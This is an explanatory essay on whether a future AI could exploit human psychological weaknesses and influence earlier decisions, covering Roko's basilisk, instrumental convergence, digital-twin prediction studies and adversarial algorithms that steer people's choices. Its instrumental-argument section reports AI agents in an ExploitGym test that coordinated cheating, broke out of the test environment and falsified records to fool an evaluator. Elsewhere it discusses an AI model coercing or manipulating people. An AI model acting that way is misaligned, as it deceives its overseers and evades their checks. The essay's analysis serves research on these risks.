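# Why a future AI might exploit human psychological and strategic weaknesses, and whether it could influence decisions made before it existed

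## The claim and the argument for it

Discussions of advanced artificial intelligence sometimes include a two-part claim about its power over people. The first part is that a sufficiently capable AI would model what people believe and want, and could exploit their errors in reasoning. The second is that this ability would let the AI influence decisions people made before it existed, because those people could predict what it would do and would take that into account. The best-known version of the second part is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted on the community blog LessWrong in 2010.

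How well the AI could predict people is easily confused with how well people in the past could predict the AI. A historian who has read all of a medieval king's letters may be able to guess what the king would have done in a crisis he never faced. That gives the historian no influence over the king, who had no idea the historian would exist. An AI could likewise understand the people of 2010 in great detail from the records they left and still have had no effect on anything they did.

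Exploitation here means gaining from a predictable error or limitation in how another agent chooses. Manipulation means steering someone's decision by bypassing or subverting their reasoning rather than by informing them. A poker player who notices that an opponent bluffs too often can exploit the opponent without manipulating anyone. A doctor who warns a smoker about cancer is informing the smoker, which is neither exploitation nor manipulation.

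### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A capable AI would model human beliefs and incentives, well enough to predict what people will do under given conditions.
2. People have weaknesses that another agent can exploit. Some are psychological, such as answering the same question differently when the wording changes. Others are strategic, such as a known habit of giving in.
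3. The AI would have reason to exploit those weaknesses, because doing so would serve its goals better than leaving people alone or dealing with them openly.
4. People living before the AI can foresee its conduct, so its conduct can affect what they decide.
5. Once it exists, the AI would have reason to carry out its threats or promises, even though the decisions it cared about already lie in the past.
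6. People would respond as the AI wants, and would not ignore it, refuse, or do the opposite.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the first part of the claim, and premises 4 to 6 extend it to decisions made before the AI existed. The two parts are fairly loosely connected, because a threat that earlier people foresee and have good reason to believe can influence them even if they reason well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of armies that execute deserters. A soldier who knows the rule and stays at his post is choosing sensibly, since running would leave him at least as badly off as fighting. Human weakness matters to the second part mainly at premise 6, where frightened or confused people might respond to a threat they have no good reason to believe.

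The claim requires all six premises to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent. *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile RationalWiki entry, lists about a dozen assumptions behind Roko's version and adds that each extra condition makes a story more compelling but less probable.

### What influencing a past decision could mean

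A past decision, here, is one that somebody made before the AI existed. The argument does not depend on the AI changing such a decision, which is impossible. If a woman kept her money in 2010, nothing an AI does in 2060 can make it true that she gave the money away. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, said when discussing Roko's idea, "the future cannot be the cause of the past."

The argument depends on expectation. Suppose a politician turns down a bribe because she cares how historians will judge her a century from now. None of those historians has been born, but her expectation of their judgment already exists and leads her to refuse. Ordinary cause and effect fully explains her choice. She would refuse even if her expectation were wrong and the historians ended up admiring corrupt politicians or forgetting her entirely.

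To tell whether the historians influenced her or only her idea of them did, we can reasonably ask whether she would have expected something different if their real standards had been different. We can call this dependence tracking. For an AI, tracking is the degree to which a person's expectation of the AI would differ if the AI's real policy differed. If there is no tracking at all, people are responding to a character they made up, and the real AI has no way to influence them.

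People also talk about influencing a past decision when they mean getting somebody to reverse it or stick with it. A chatbot might persuade a couple to back out of the house purchase they agreed to last week, or to go through with it despite a bad survey. Either way, it changes what they do now, not what they decided last week. This requires an AI that already exists and no foresight from anyone, so evidence that AI systems can do it is not evidence that a future AI can affect people who lived before it.

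### Some terms from game theory

Game theory deals with choices where one agent's best option depends on what other agents will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. For the rock, only things like weight and slope matter. The person may dodge or hit back, depending on what he expects the kicker to do next. People who try to anticipate a future AI, and an AI that reasons about what they anticipated, would be in this kind of situation, though the people would have to act before the AI exists.

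**Utility** is a number that stands for how much an agent prefers an outcome. If Ana likes a picnic in the sun best, staying home second, and a picnic in the rain least, she might give them 10, 4 and 0.

**Expected value** is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Politics as Charity*, a LessWrong post about voting, gives the example of Jane, a voter whom new dairy tariffs would cost $20,000. Her vote against them has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter, so its expected value to her is two cents, too little to justify the hour it takes to vote.

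The same arithmetic applies to threats. Let *L* be the threatened harm, *c* the loss from complying, and *p* the amount by which complying lowers the chance of the harm. On expected value alone, complying is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces a later comment in which Roko put the chance of coming to harm through such ideas at something like one in 500. If complying removed all of that risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the harm was more than 500 times as bad as the loss from complying.

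The harm of prolonged torture easily exceeds that threshold. This is why people compare the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven or hell is reason enough to live religiously. The anthropologist Beth Singler makes the comparison in the title of her article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. But *p* is a difference between two probabilities, and a frightening story about one particular AI is little help in estimating that difference. If some other AI were just as likely to punish the people who helped, *p* would be zero, and no amount of threatened harm would give anyone a reason to comply.

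A **threat** is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, and a promise is a declared intention to benefit them if they do. Carrying out either often leaves the speaker worse off. Either is credible when the other party has good reason to expect the speaker to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compares a private citizen and an insurance company, each threatening to sue after a car accident. The company's threat is more credible because it will have other accidents to settle, and backing down would damage its reputation in those.

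A **commitment** is a step that binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not want to take. One of Schelling's examples is a house buyer who has made a bet with a third party that makes it expensive for him to pay more than $16,000. The seller now has reason to believe that $16,000 is his limit. The seller can still try to get the third party to call off the bet, so the commitment holds only as long as that person refuses. A more drastic example is Cortez, who in the traditional story burned his own ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, and made sure the Aztecs saw the fire.

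Schelling notes that such tactics depend on making a commitment and communicating it persuasively. An AI that does not exist yet cannot do either, so earlier people have to work out its commitments for themselves. This is a large part of why premise 4 is harder to satisfy than it first looks.

A **policy** is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might face. Game theorists call much the same thing a strategy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes as specifying a player's choice for each time she has to choose. A shop that never gives refunds without a receipt will sometimes turn away an honest customer and lose by it that day. The policy may still save the shop money overall, because people with false claims stop trying.

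*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on how rational agents should choose, applies this thinking to blackmail. Its imaginary agent, Fiona, refuses to pay even after receiving a blackmail letter, because agents who refuse get fewer such letters.

Premise 5 needs this sort of policy reasoning. Punishing people for decisions they have already made would gain the AI nothing at that point. Any gain would come from being the kind of AI that earlier people could expect to punish them. But people can adopt policies too, and a firm policy of ignoring threats from the future would remove that gain.

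### Roko's post and what happened to it

Roko's post grew out of a worry about charity. On 22 July 2010 he published *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, which argued that generous donors get a bad deal. Their friends, partners and families bear the cost of the giving and show their displeasure, while the billions of people who benefit each gain too little to repay them. The next day he published a follow-up, *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, which described a future beneficiary that might have both the means and the motive to pressure donors.

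That beneficiary was an AI built to pursue coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want with more knowledge and reflection. Yudkowsky had proposed CEV as the goal for a safe superintelligent AI. Such an AI would prevent an enormous amount of death and suffering, so by its own values it should have come into existence as early as possible.

Roko suggested that the AI might therefore "have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) but gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. People who had ignored the subject would not be punished. The most likely targets would be those who had thought about this argument, because they were supposedly better able to simulate the AI's reasoning. Roko granted that this would be unjust but thought a utilitarian AI would accept this kind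 of injustice.

Roko's AI is well-meaning, and it influences people through a threat they foresee, without needing them to make a mistake. The post is therefore an argument for the second part of the claim, and it assumes that the AI can model people. Roko was not the first to explore the idea. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points to a March 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong on "acausal blackmail". "Acausal" means that the blackmail works through one agent's accurate prediction of another, with no causal signal from the predicted agent to the predictor.

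Roko's post argued against giving an AI the goal of CEV, though many retellings reverse this conclusion. Roko reasoned that nobody should build an AI with that goal if it would torture people who donated too little. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger quotes an exchange from the original comments. Another user objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute that hoped to build the AI, rather than bring in more donations. Roko agreed: "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Roko wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would prevent the AI from using negative incentives against people working to reduce existential risk.

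LessWrong's wiki page on the episode says most commenters rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already existed would see punishing people for past decisions as a waste of resources. LessWrong has an obvious interest in that account, but RationalWiki, which is not sympathetic to the site, also describes extensive refutations in the comments. RationalWiki adds that some commenters took the idea seriously enough to complain that reading the post had put them at greater risk.

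Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, much of it in capital letters, that called Roko an idiot and argued that people should not think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give those blackmailers a motive. According to RationalWiki, within about four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and its discussion, citing psychological harm to some readers, and banned the topic. Many outsiders took this as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right, and that he had deleted the post as a precaution in case some unknown variant of the idea worked, because exposing anyone to it had no benefit.

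The ban lasted until October 2015 and did much to make the idea famous. For years RationalWiki was the main source on the discussion, while LessWrong's own users could not openly describe it or correct accounts of it. In 2014 *Slate* ran an article headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Other outlets presented Roko's post as an attempt to frighten people into funding AI research, but Bensinger pointed out that none of them cited an example of anyone using it that way.

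## Whether a capable AI would model human beliefs and incentives

Premise 1 is that a capable AI would model people well enough to predict what they will do under given conditions. The usual argument for it is that an AI will pursue any goal more effectively if it can predict the people around it. Another argument is based on training, since today's language models learn from text that people wrote. We can't tell from either argument how accurate the predictions would be for any one person, but researchers have begun to measure that.

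### The instrumental argument

The argument about goals comes mainly from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities unless their designers specifically counteracted this. Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Very different final goals can lead to similar intermediate ones, which Bostrom called instrumental because the AI would value them only as means. For example, an AI built to make paperclips and one built to prove theorems would both need computers and electricity, and neither could finish its work if it were switched off.

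Applied to people, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI has a goal, and it picks actions according to how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. People control much of what the AI could use, including money, land, computers and legal permission to act.
3. People also react to what the AI does. They can sell to it, sue it, compete with it or shut it down.
4. How well an action turns out therefore often depends on what people do next, and an AI that can predict this will choose better actions.

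Suppose an AI manages a mine and needs to build a road through a village. It has to work out what price the villagers would accept and whether they would block the road if nobody consulted them. To do this, it needs to know what they believe as well as what they want, because a farmer who believes the mine is poisoning her well may refuse a price she would otherwise take, even if the well is clean.

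The argument is plausible, but its conclusion is fairly modest. An AI has less use for predictions about people if its task hardly involves them, or if it is so powerful that their reactions make no difference. Its predictions also need to be only as detailed as its plans require. A supermarket, for example, can predict its Saturday bread sales without knowing anything about individual customers.

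Real systems provide some evidence of this kind of reasoning. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated an incident during OpenAI's tests on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some tasks were, by accident, impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 AI agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. They expected an automated evaluator to read their logs and reject certain solutions, and hundreds broke out of the test environment and falsified records of their actions. The agents were anticipating a program's reaction, but an AI could reason about a human inspector in the same way.

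A language model can also learn about people even if it has no use for the knowledge. Developers train such models largely by having them predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. When the text is a complaint from a tenant whose heating has failed, the model will predict better if it has learned what tenants want and what they tend to believe about landlords. It would learn this even if its developers only wanted it to write software.

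Models pick up broad but uneven knowledge this way. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared the words that people and three fairly small language models associate with a given word. The models' associations contained information about, for example, how pleasant people find a word, but people's own associations contained more. Fewer than half of the words in the human and model word-association networks overlapped.

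### Capability, disposition and reason

An AI is *capable* of exploiting people if it could predict their errors and benefit from them. It is *disposed* to exploit them if it tends to do so when it gets the chance. It has *reason* to exploit them if this would serve its goals better than its other options. These can occur separately. A retired con artist may know how to cheat someone but have no inclination to do it. A taxi driver who picks up a lost tourist has a reason to take a longer route, but may be too honest to do it or too new to the city to know one.

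The instrumental argument is about what an AI has reason to do, so we can use it to predict behaviour only if the AI reliably acts on its reasons. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that advanced systems have to be like that. An ideal utility maximiser always takes whichever action best promotes its goal, but real systems can push towards an outcome in many situations without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. Grace calls these systems pseudo-agents and places them on a rough spectrum, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would influence your culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

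Grace imagines a social media account run by a system made of a huge number of reflexes. The system might predict quite accurately which posts followers will like without being disposed to look for new ways of influencing them. Grace also suggests that customers may prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

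This is a good reason not to assume that every capable AI will exploit people, but some still might. Grace admits that people also have incentives to build systems closer to the maximising end, because such systems save their users the work of planning. The ExploitGym agents also don't look much like a bundle of reflexes. According to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group, not because they had a particular plan to cheat with it.

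Some people answer doubts like Grace's by arguing that competent agents will become maximisers because other agents could otherwise exploit them. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. He has tea, and pays a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. He is back where he started, but three pennies poorer. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out such circles, will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. According to this argument, if a sophisticated AI would avoid traps like this one, it will satisfy the conditions.

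Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds several gaps in this argument:

- One of the four conditions is continuity, which roughly says that a small enough risk of something bad can be worth taking for something better. Nobody has shown that violating it leads to a guaranteed loss. At worst, the agent will pay a penny to avoid a risk however tiny the risk is.
- Avoiding every possible trap takes effort and computing power that could go to something more useful, and most of the traps will never come up. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, and companies still manage in very competitive markets.
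- Any behaviour at all can be described as maximising some utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises expected utility tells us little about what it will do.

Bales asks whether other agents could exploit an AI, not whether the AI would exploit people. The answer still matters for premise 3, because it means we cannot infer that a system will take every profitable opportunity just because it is very competent. We would also need to know its goals. Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of being exploited will push AI systems towards maximising, especially in situations they often meet.

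Bales also points out that real exploitation seldom works through circular preferences. Fraudsters give people false information, and some employers rely on their economic power. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences would be just as vulnerable to these methods.

Even an AI that maximises consistently and cares nothing for people might have reason to deal with them openly. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that wants zinc that people own and can either buy it or steal it. Stealing is the AI's best option if people don't punish it and its worst if they do. People will punish a theft only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it. The AI foresees their response, so it buys the zinc if they would punish theft and steals it otherwise.

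Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. It may still hold back if people can move to the territory of a rival AI, or if they would produce less after losing everything. Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything this year, *s* what it gains in each later year if it does so, and *T* what it gains every year by taking a moderate share. Let *δ* be how much it values next year's gains relative to this year's, as a number between 0 and 1. Over an unlimited future, moderation is at least as good when

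*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI will hold back as long as *δ* is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. A patient AI still takes a share of people's zinc and gives them nothing in return. In a final version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough for themselves, and a patient enough AI will pay them in advance to produce more.

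The model assumes that people make something the AI wants and that they can see what the AI has done. But someone who falls for a clever manipulation may think he got a good deal, and people can't punish a theft they haven't noticed. Thompson's results are therefore more reassuring about open coercion than about hidden manipulation. They also somewhat support premise 1, because in the versions where people can respond, the AI chooses its actions by predicting their response.

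### How well current systems predict one person

Much of the direct evidence comes from digital twins, which are models that each use data about one real person to predict how that person would answer or choose. Researchers ask the twin and the person the same questions and compare the answers.

The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they did all of this again, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person was.

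In a revised version of the study, the twins ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age, race and political orientation, matched 60.4 percent of the person's survey answers, hardly better than the 59.3 percent matched by always choosing the most common answer. Twins given both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8 percent. The participants themselves repeated 79.5 percent of their answers two weeks later.

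The original version of the study had a more striking headline result, that the twins were 85 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, calls this the strongest evidence available that a model can reproduce a particular person, but notes that it covers only questionnaires and tasks, not whether the person's friends could tell the difference. The scale is also easy to misread, because on the revised study's figures, always picking the most common answer would score about 75 percent on the same scale without any knowledge of the individual.

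The interviews did not help the twins predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. This is probably the part of the study most relevant to exploitation, since the games involved real money and other people.

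*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins of individual people. Its 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions over four sessions, taking about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and classic experiments on biased judgement. The last session repeated 88 of the earlier questions. Accuracy measures how close two answers are. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 83 percent. People's repeated answers scored 81.7 percent against their earlier ones. The twins scored 71.7 percent, about 88 percent of the human score.

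A larger test with the same people was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) brought back 1,784 of them for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, were given each person's full set of earlier answers. They scored 74.8 percent, while twins given only demographic facts scored 74.6 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

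| What the predictor had | Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | Peng and colleagues: closeness to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 35% | 62.9% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | not reported |
| A language model, but no facts about the person | not reported | 73.4% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| The fullest record of the person | 72.8% | 74.8% |
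| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | not reported |

The two columns use different measures, so a number in one cannot be compared with a number in the other.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers put people in exactly the right order and spacing, and 0 would mean they didn't help predict who would answer higher. The average was 0.20, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence. When the twins were given only demographic facts, the average was 0.145, so the fuller records helped somewhat.

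An AI that exploits people's errors must be able to predict them, and the twins tended to be too rational. In Zhang and Ma's study, twins based on six different models reproduced 5 to 11 of 16 bias effects found among the Twin-2K-500 participants. One experiment gives people a high or low number before asking how many African countries there are, and the number usually pulls their estimates towards it. The twins mostly gave the correct answer, 54. In another, around 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but for the five models with reported figures, 0.2 to 9.4 percent of twins refused.

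A model can explain a human bias such as anchoring, in which a high or low starting number shifts people's estimates, and still fail to show it when playing a person. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins were strongly swayed by default options in a classic experiment, which the model had probably read about, but not in a new experiment that tested the same thing.

Twins can also roughly reproduce a bias across a group while failing to predict individuals' answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. One tested framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. Among people who saw the same wording, however, the correlation between a person's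 answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

Wang and colleagues tested whether twins could replace some of a study's participants without making its results less precise, which they call statistical substitutability. They imagined studies that had recruited only 90 percent of the planned participants and asked whether twins could make up for the rest. At the experiments' actual sizes, the twins failed in all 500 trials for each experiment. In a political study, where a person's party was directly relevant to the answers, the best of six models reached a correlation of 0.22, which is better but still weak.

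To model people of the past, a future AI would have to work from ordinary records rather than answers to a 500-question survey. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. Having the posts did not consistently make the models more accurate. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait, and often gave fairly average answers for people at the extremes. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may well do better.

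Another approach is to train a model specifically on human choices. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that Centaur's developers trained it on 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to Wang and colleagues, this improved predictions for new participants and new experiments. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their twins, it was worse than GPT at imitating particular people. They suggest that the underlying Llama model may be too weak, or that their questions were too unlike Centaur's training data.

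### Knowing the population and knowing the person

Suppose researchers ask people how likely they would be to return a lost wallet, on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone answers between 75 and 95, and the average is 85. A program that predicts 85 for everyone will never be off by more than 10 points, so it will score at least 90 percent for accuracy, but its predictions can't show which of two neighbours is more likely to keep the wallet.

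In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), Ahn, Mao and Lee found that much of the reported accuracy of digital twins comes from predicting the average answer to each question. They split each answer into that average and the person's deviation from it. In four datasets, the twins' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variation in these deviations. Predicting the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

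Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to test whether the deviations were mostly random, and therefore unpredictable. They estimated that 61.2 percent of the variation in the deviations was stable, meaning that it persisted when people answered again about four weeks later, and that the other 38.8 percent was noise. Of the stable variation, 6.4 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The remaining 54.8 points were specific to the question, as when somebody is unusually keen on jazz but unusually hostile to opera. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent.

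The twins' predictions did reflect something about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person with the predictions of another participant's twin, the variation explained in the data from Peng and colleagues' studies fell from 4.4 percent to almost nothing. A simple statistical method, trained on the same records and on other people's answers to the question, explained 9 percent. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the twins were not given those other answers, but it suggests that a more capable AI could get more out of the same information.

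In contrast to these results, Park and colleagues' best twins beat the most common answer by more than 13 percentage points. The difference is probably due partly to the subjects of the questions. Park's participants had talked for two hours about their lives and society, and the survey asked about politics, religion and family. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in Twin-2K-500. The question-specific knowledge that the twins recovered accounted for 13.4 percent of the variation in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 percent on 29 questions about other things. Newer models may also explain some of the difference, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 in Ahn and colleagues' comparison.

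For many kinds of exploitation, it is enough to know how people behave in general. A scammer who emails a million people does not need to know which of them will reply. Researchers have trained an adversary program on a neural-network model of how people choose. A blackmailer, however, has to know what a particular person fears and how that person will react. So premise 1 is fairly well supported as a claim about people in general, but current systems are a long way from showing that an AI could predict each individual across a wide range of situations.

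### Limits that more intelligence may not remove

Future systems will surely do better than these twins, but some obstacles, such as missing records, have little to do with intelligence. Two sisters from the same village might leave behind identical census entries and tax returns, even though one would have hidden a fugitive and the other would have called the police. An AI with only these records must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one of them however intelligent it is. *Synthetic Personalities* similarly calls every digital twin "a lossy representation" of the person.

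An AI can infer more from a record than the record states. If somebody mentioned being a full-time student, Park and colleagues' twins could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. Even so, the two-hour interviews stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the other half, the twins had to rely on general knowledge about people. More of the same material does not necessarily help much. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. An AI would need records that cover the relevant subjects, and for most people who have ever lived, nobody made such records.

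People's own inconsistency is another obstacle to predicting them, although it limits accuracy less than it seems to. Suppose a man asked the same yes-or-no question on different days says yes 80 percent of the time, at random. Two of his answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. A program that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time, so it will predict his answer better than his own earlier answer does. An AI could do better still if it knew what made him say no on the other days, such as a bad night's sleep, but it would need information about that particular day, which old records rarely contain.

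The last obstacle is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days. This exponential growth is why detailed weather forecasts become worthless after about ten days. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos may also limit predictions of human behaviour. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Whether the whole brain does so in ways that affect people's decisions is still unknown, but Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle.

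Several readers replied that an AI does not need to predict people precisely to control them, just as a good pinball player can keep correcting the ball's path without foreseeing all of it. This is a strong reply for living people, because an AI could see how someone responds to one message before choosing the next. It does not apply to people who died before the AI existed, because the AI would have only the records they left and could not watch their responses to correct its mistakes.

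## How psychological weaknesses can be exploited

Premise 2 says that people have weaknesses another agent can exploit. A psychological weakness is a predictable departure from what a person would choose on reflection. For example, a man might keep paying for a gym he never visits because cancelling takes a phone call, even though he would say no if asked whether he wanted to pay for another year. The gym can budget for his payments because his mistake is predictable. Nobody could plan around a one-off mistake, such as taking the wrong coat home from a party.

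A rough test for telling whether influence exploits a weakness or offers good reasons is whether it would still persuade the person once they understood how it worked. If a woman decides against a used car because a mechanic warns her about its worn brakes, she will stand by her decision. If the seller hurries her into buying it by inventing a rival customer, she will feel cheated when she finds out. The test is harder to apply to someone who has just read forty claims in fifteen minutes and checked none of them, and much of the recent evidence is about people in roughly that position.

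### Steering simple choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that finds weaknesses without anyone telling it what they are. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers record people doing a task in the ordinary way. They train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far, which gives them an imitation of a human player.
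2. They stop training the imitation and train a second program, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary controls what the imitation sees, and it scores whenever the imitation does what the adversary wants. This takes hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than anyone could run with real people.
3. They try the adversary on new people. The imitation no longer makes any choices. It follows the person's choices instead, and the adversary uses its internal state as a running summary of what that person has learned.

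One of their experiments used a "bandit" task, named after slot machines. The task comes from a research competition launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A player chooses between two squares 100 times, and after each choice a happy or sad face shows whether she has won a cent. The adversary tries to make her prefer one of the squares, called the target. The rules require it to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't put more rewards on the target.

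Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target 70 percent of the time although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

Players see only the rewards on the square they choose. The adversary exploited this by putting rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and on the other square when she was likely to miss them. Suppose she picks the target 70 times and finds 20 rewards, and picks the other square 30 times and finds 4. In her experience, the target has a reward 29 percent of the time and the other square 13 percent, although each has one 25 percent of the time.

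In simulations, the adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target and then gave them less often, which saved some for later while the player kept choosing the target. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly increased the rewards on the target to bring her back. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and return to the target. With these players, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

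These tactics depended on which learner the adversary was trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays, and it got the algorithm to choose the target 73 percent of the time. Against the model imitating people, the same adversary succeeded only 58 percent of the time. The adversary trained on people succeeded 55 percent of the time against Q-learning. This is good evidence that steering someone depends on an accurate model of how they learn, although here a general model of people, updated with what each player did, was enough.

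It is less obvious that the players were irrational, since a sensible person with no reason to suspect the game might draw the same conclusion from the same rewards. But a later study of the same task showed that the preference did cost people money. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe an algorithm they entered in the competition, whose organisers tested all the entries on 3,521 people. Among the people who played against their algorithm, those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, and the rest won 24.6.

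Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote their algorithm by hand, based on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns. It rewards choosing the target in a steady rhythm, and the gaps between rewards slowly lengthen as the player keeps choosing it. If the player chooses the other square, the rhythm stops and starts again only when she has settled back on the target. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, more than with any other entry and about the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' neural networks.

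*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that precise mathematical models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the competition, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think their result shows the value of a simple qualitative idea. Either way, exploiting people in this task did not require superhuman insight into them.

We should be careful about generalising from the size of these effects. The players had no existing preference between the two squares for the algorithm to overcome, and it controlled everything they learned about them. Attempts to steer people in ordinary life have had much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, the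 meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations. The effect of the researchers' own algorithm was 1.16.

### What the adversary needs to see

The bandit adversary is a closed-loop system, which means it receives each response before selecting its next action. Dezfouli and colleagues built an open-loop adversary, which receives no information about the person's responses, for a test of self-control. People saw 350 shapes, one at a time, and had to press the space bar for one kind, which appeared 90 percent of the time, and do nothing for the other. The adversary could control only the order of the shapes.

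The adversary still had some effect. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The imitation, trained on data from 770 people, reproduced players' tendency to get careless as the test goes on, so the adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end. It couldn't put them all there, because players would then have to stay alert only for a short stretch.

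The bandit competition had separate tracks for algorithms that reacted to the player and for schedules fixed in advance, so the two approaches can be roughly compared. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm, which reacted to the player, beat a fixed schedule by about five percentage points. Reacting to the player therefore helped, but a designer who knew how people generally behave could get much of the effect without it.

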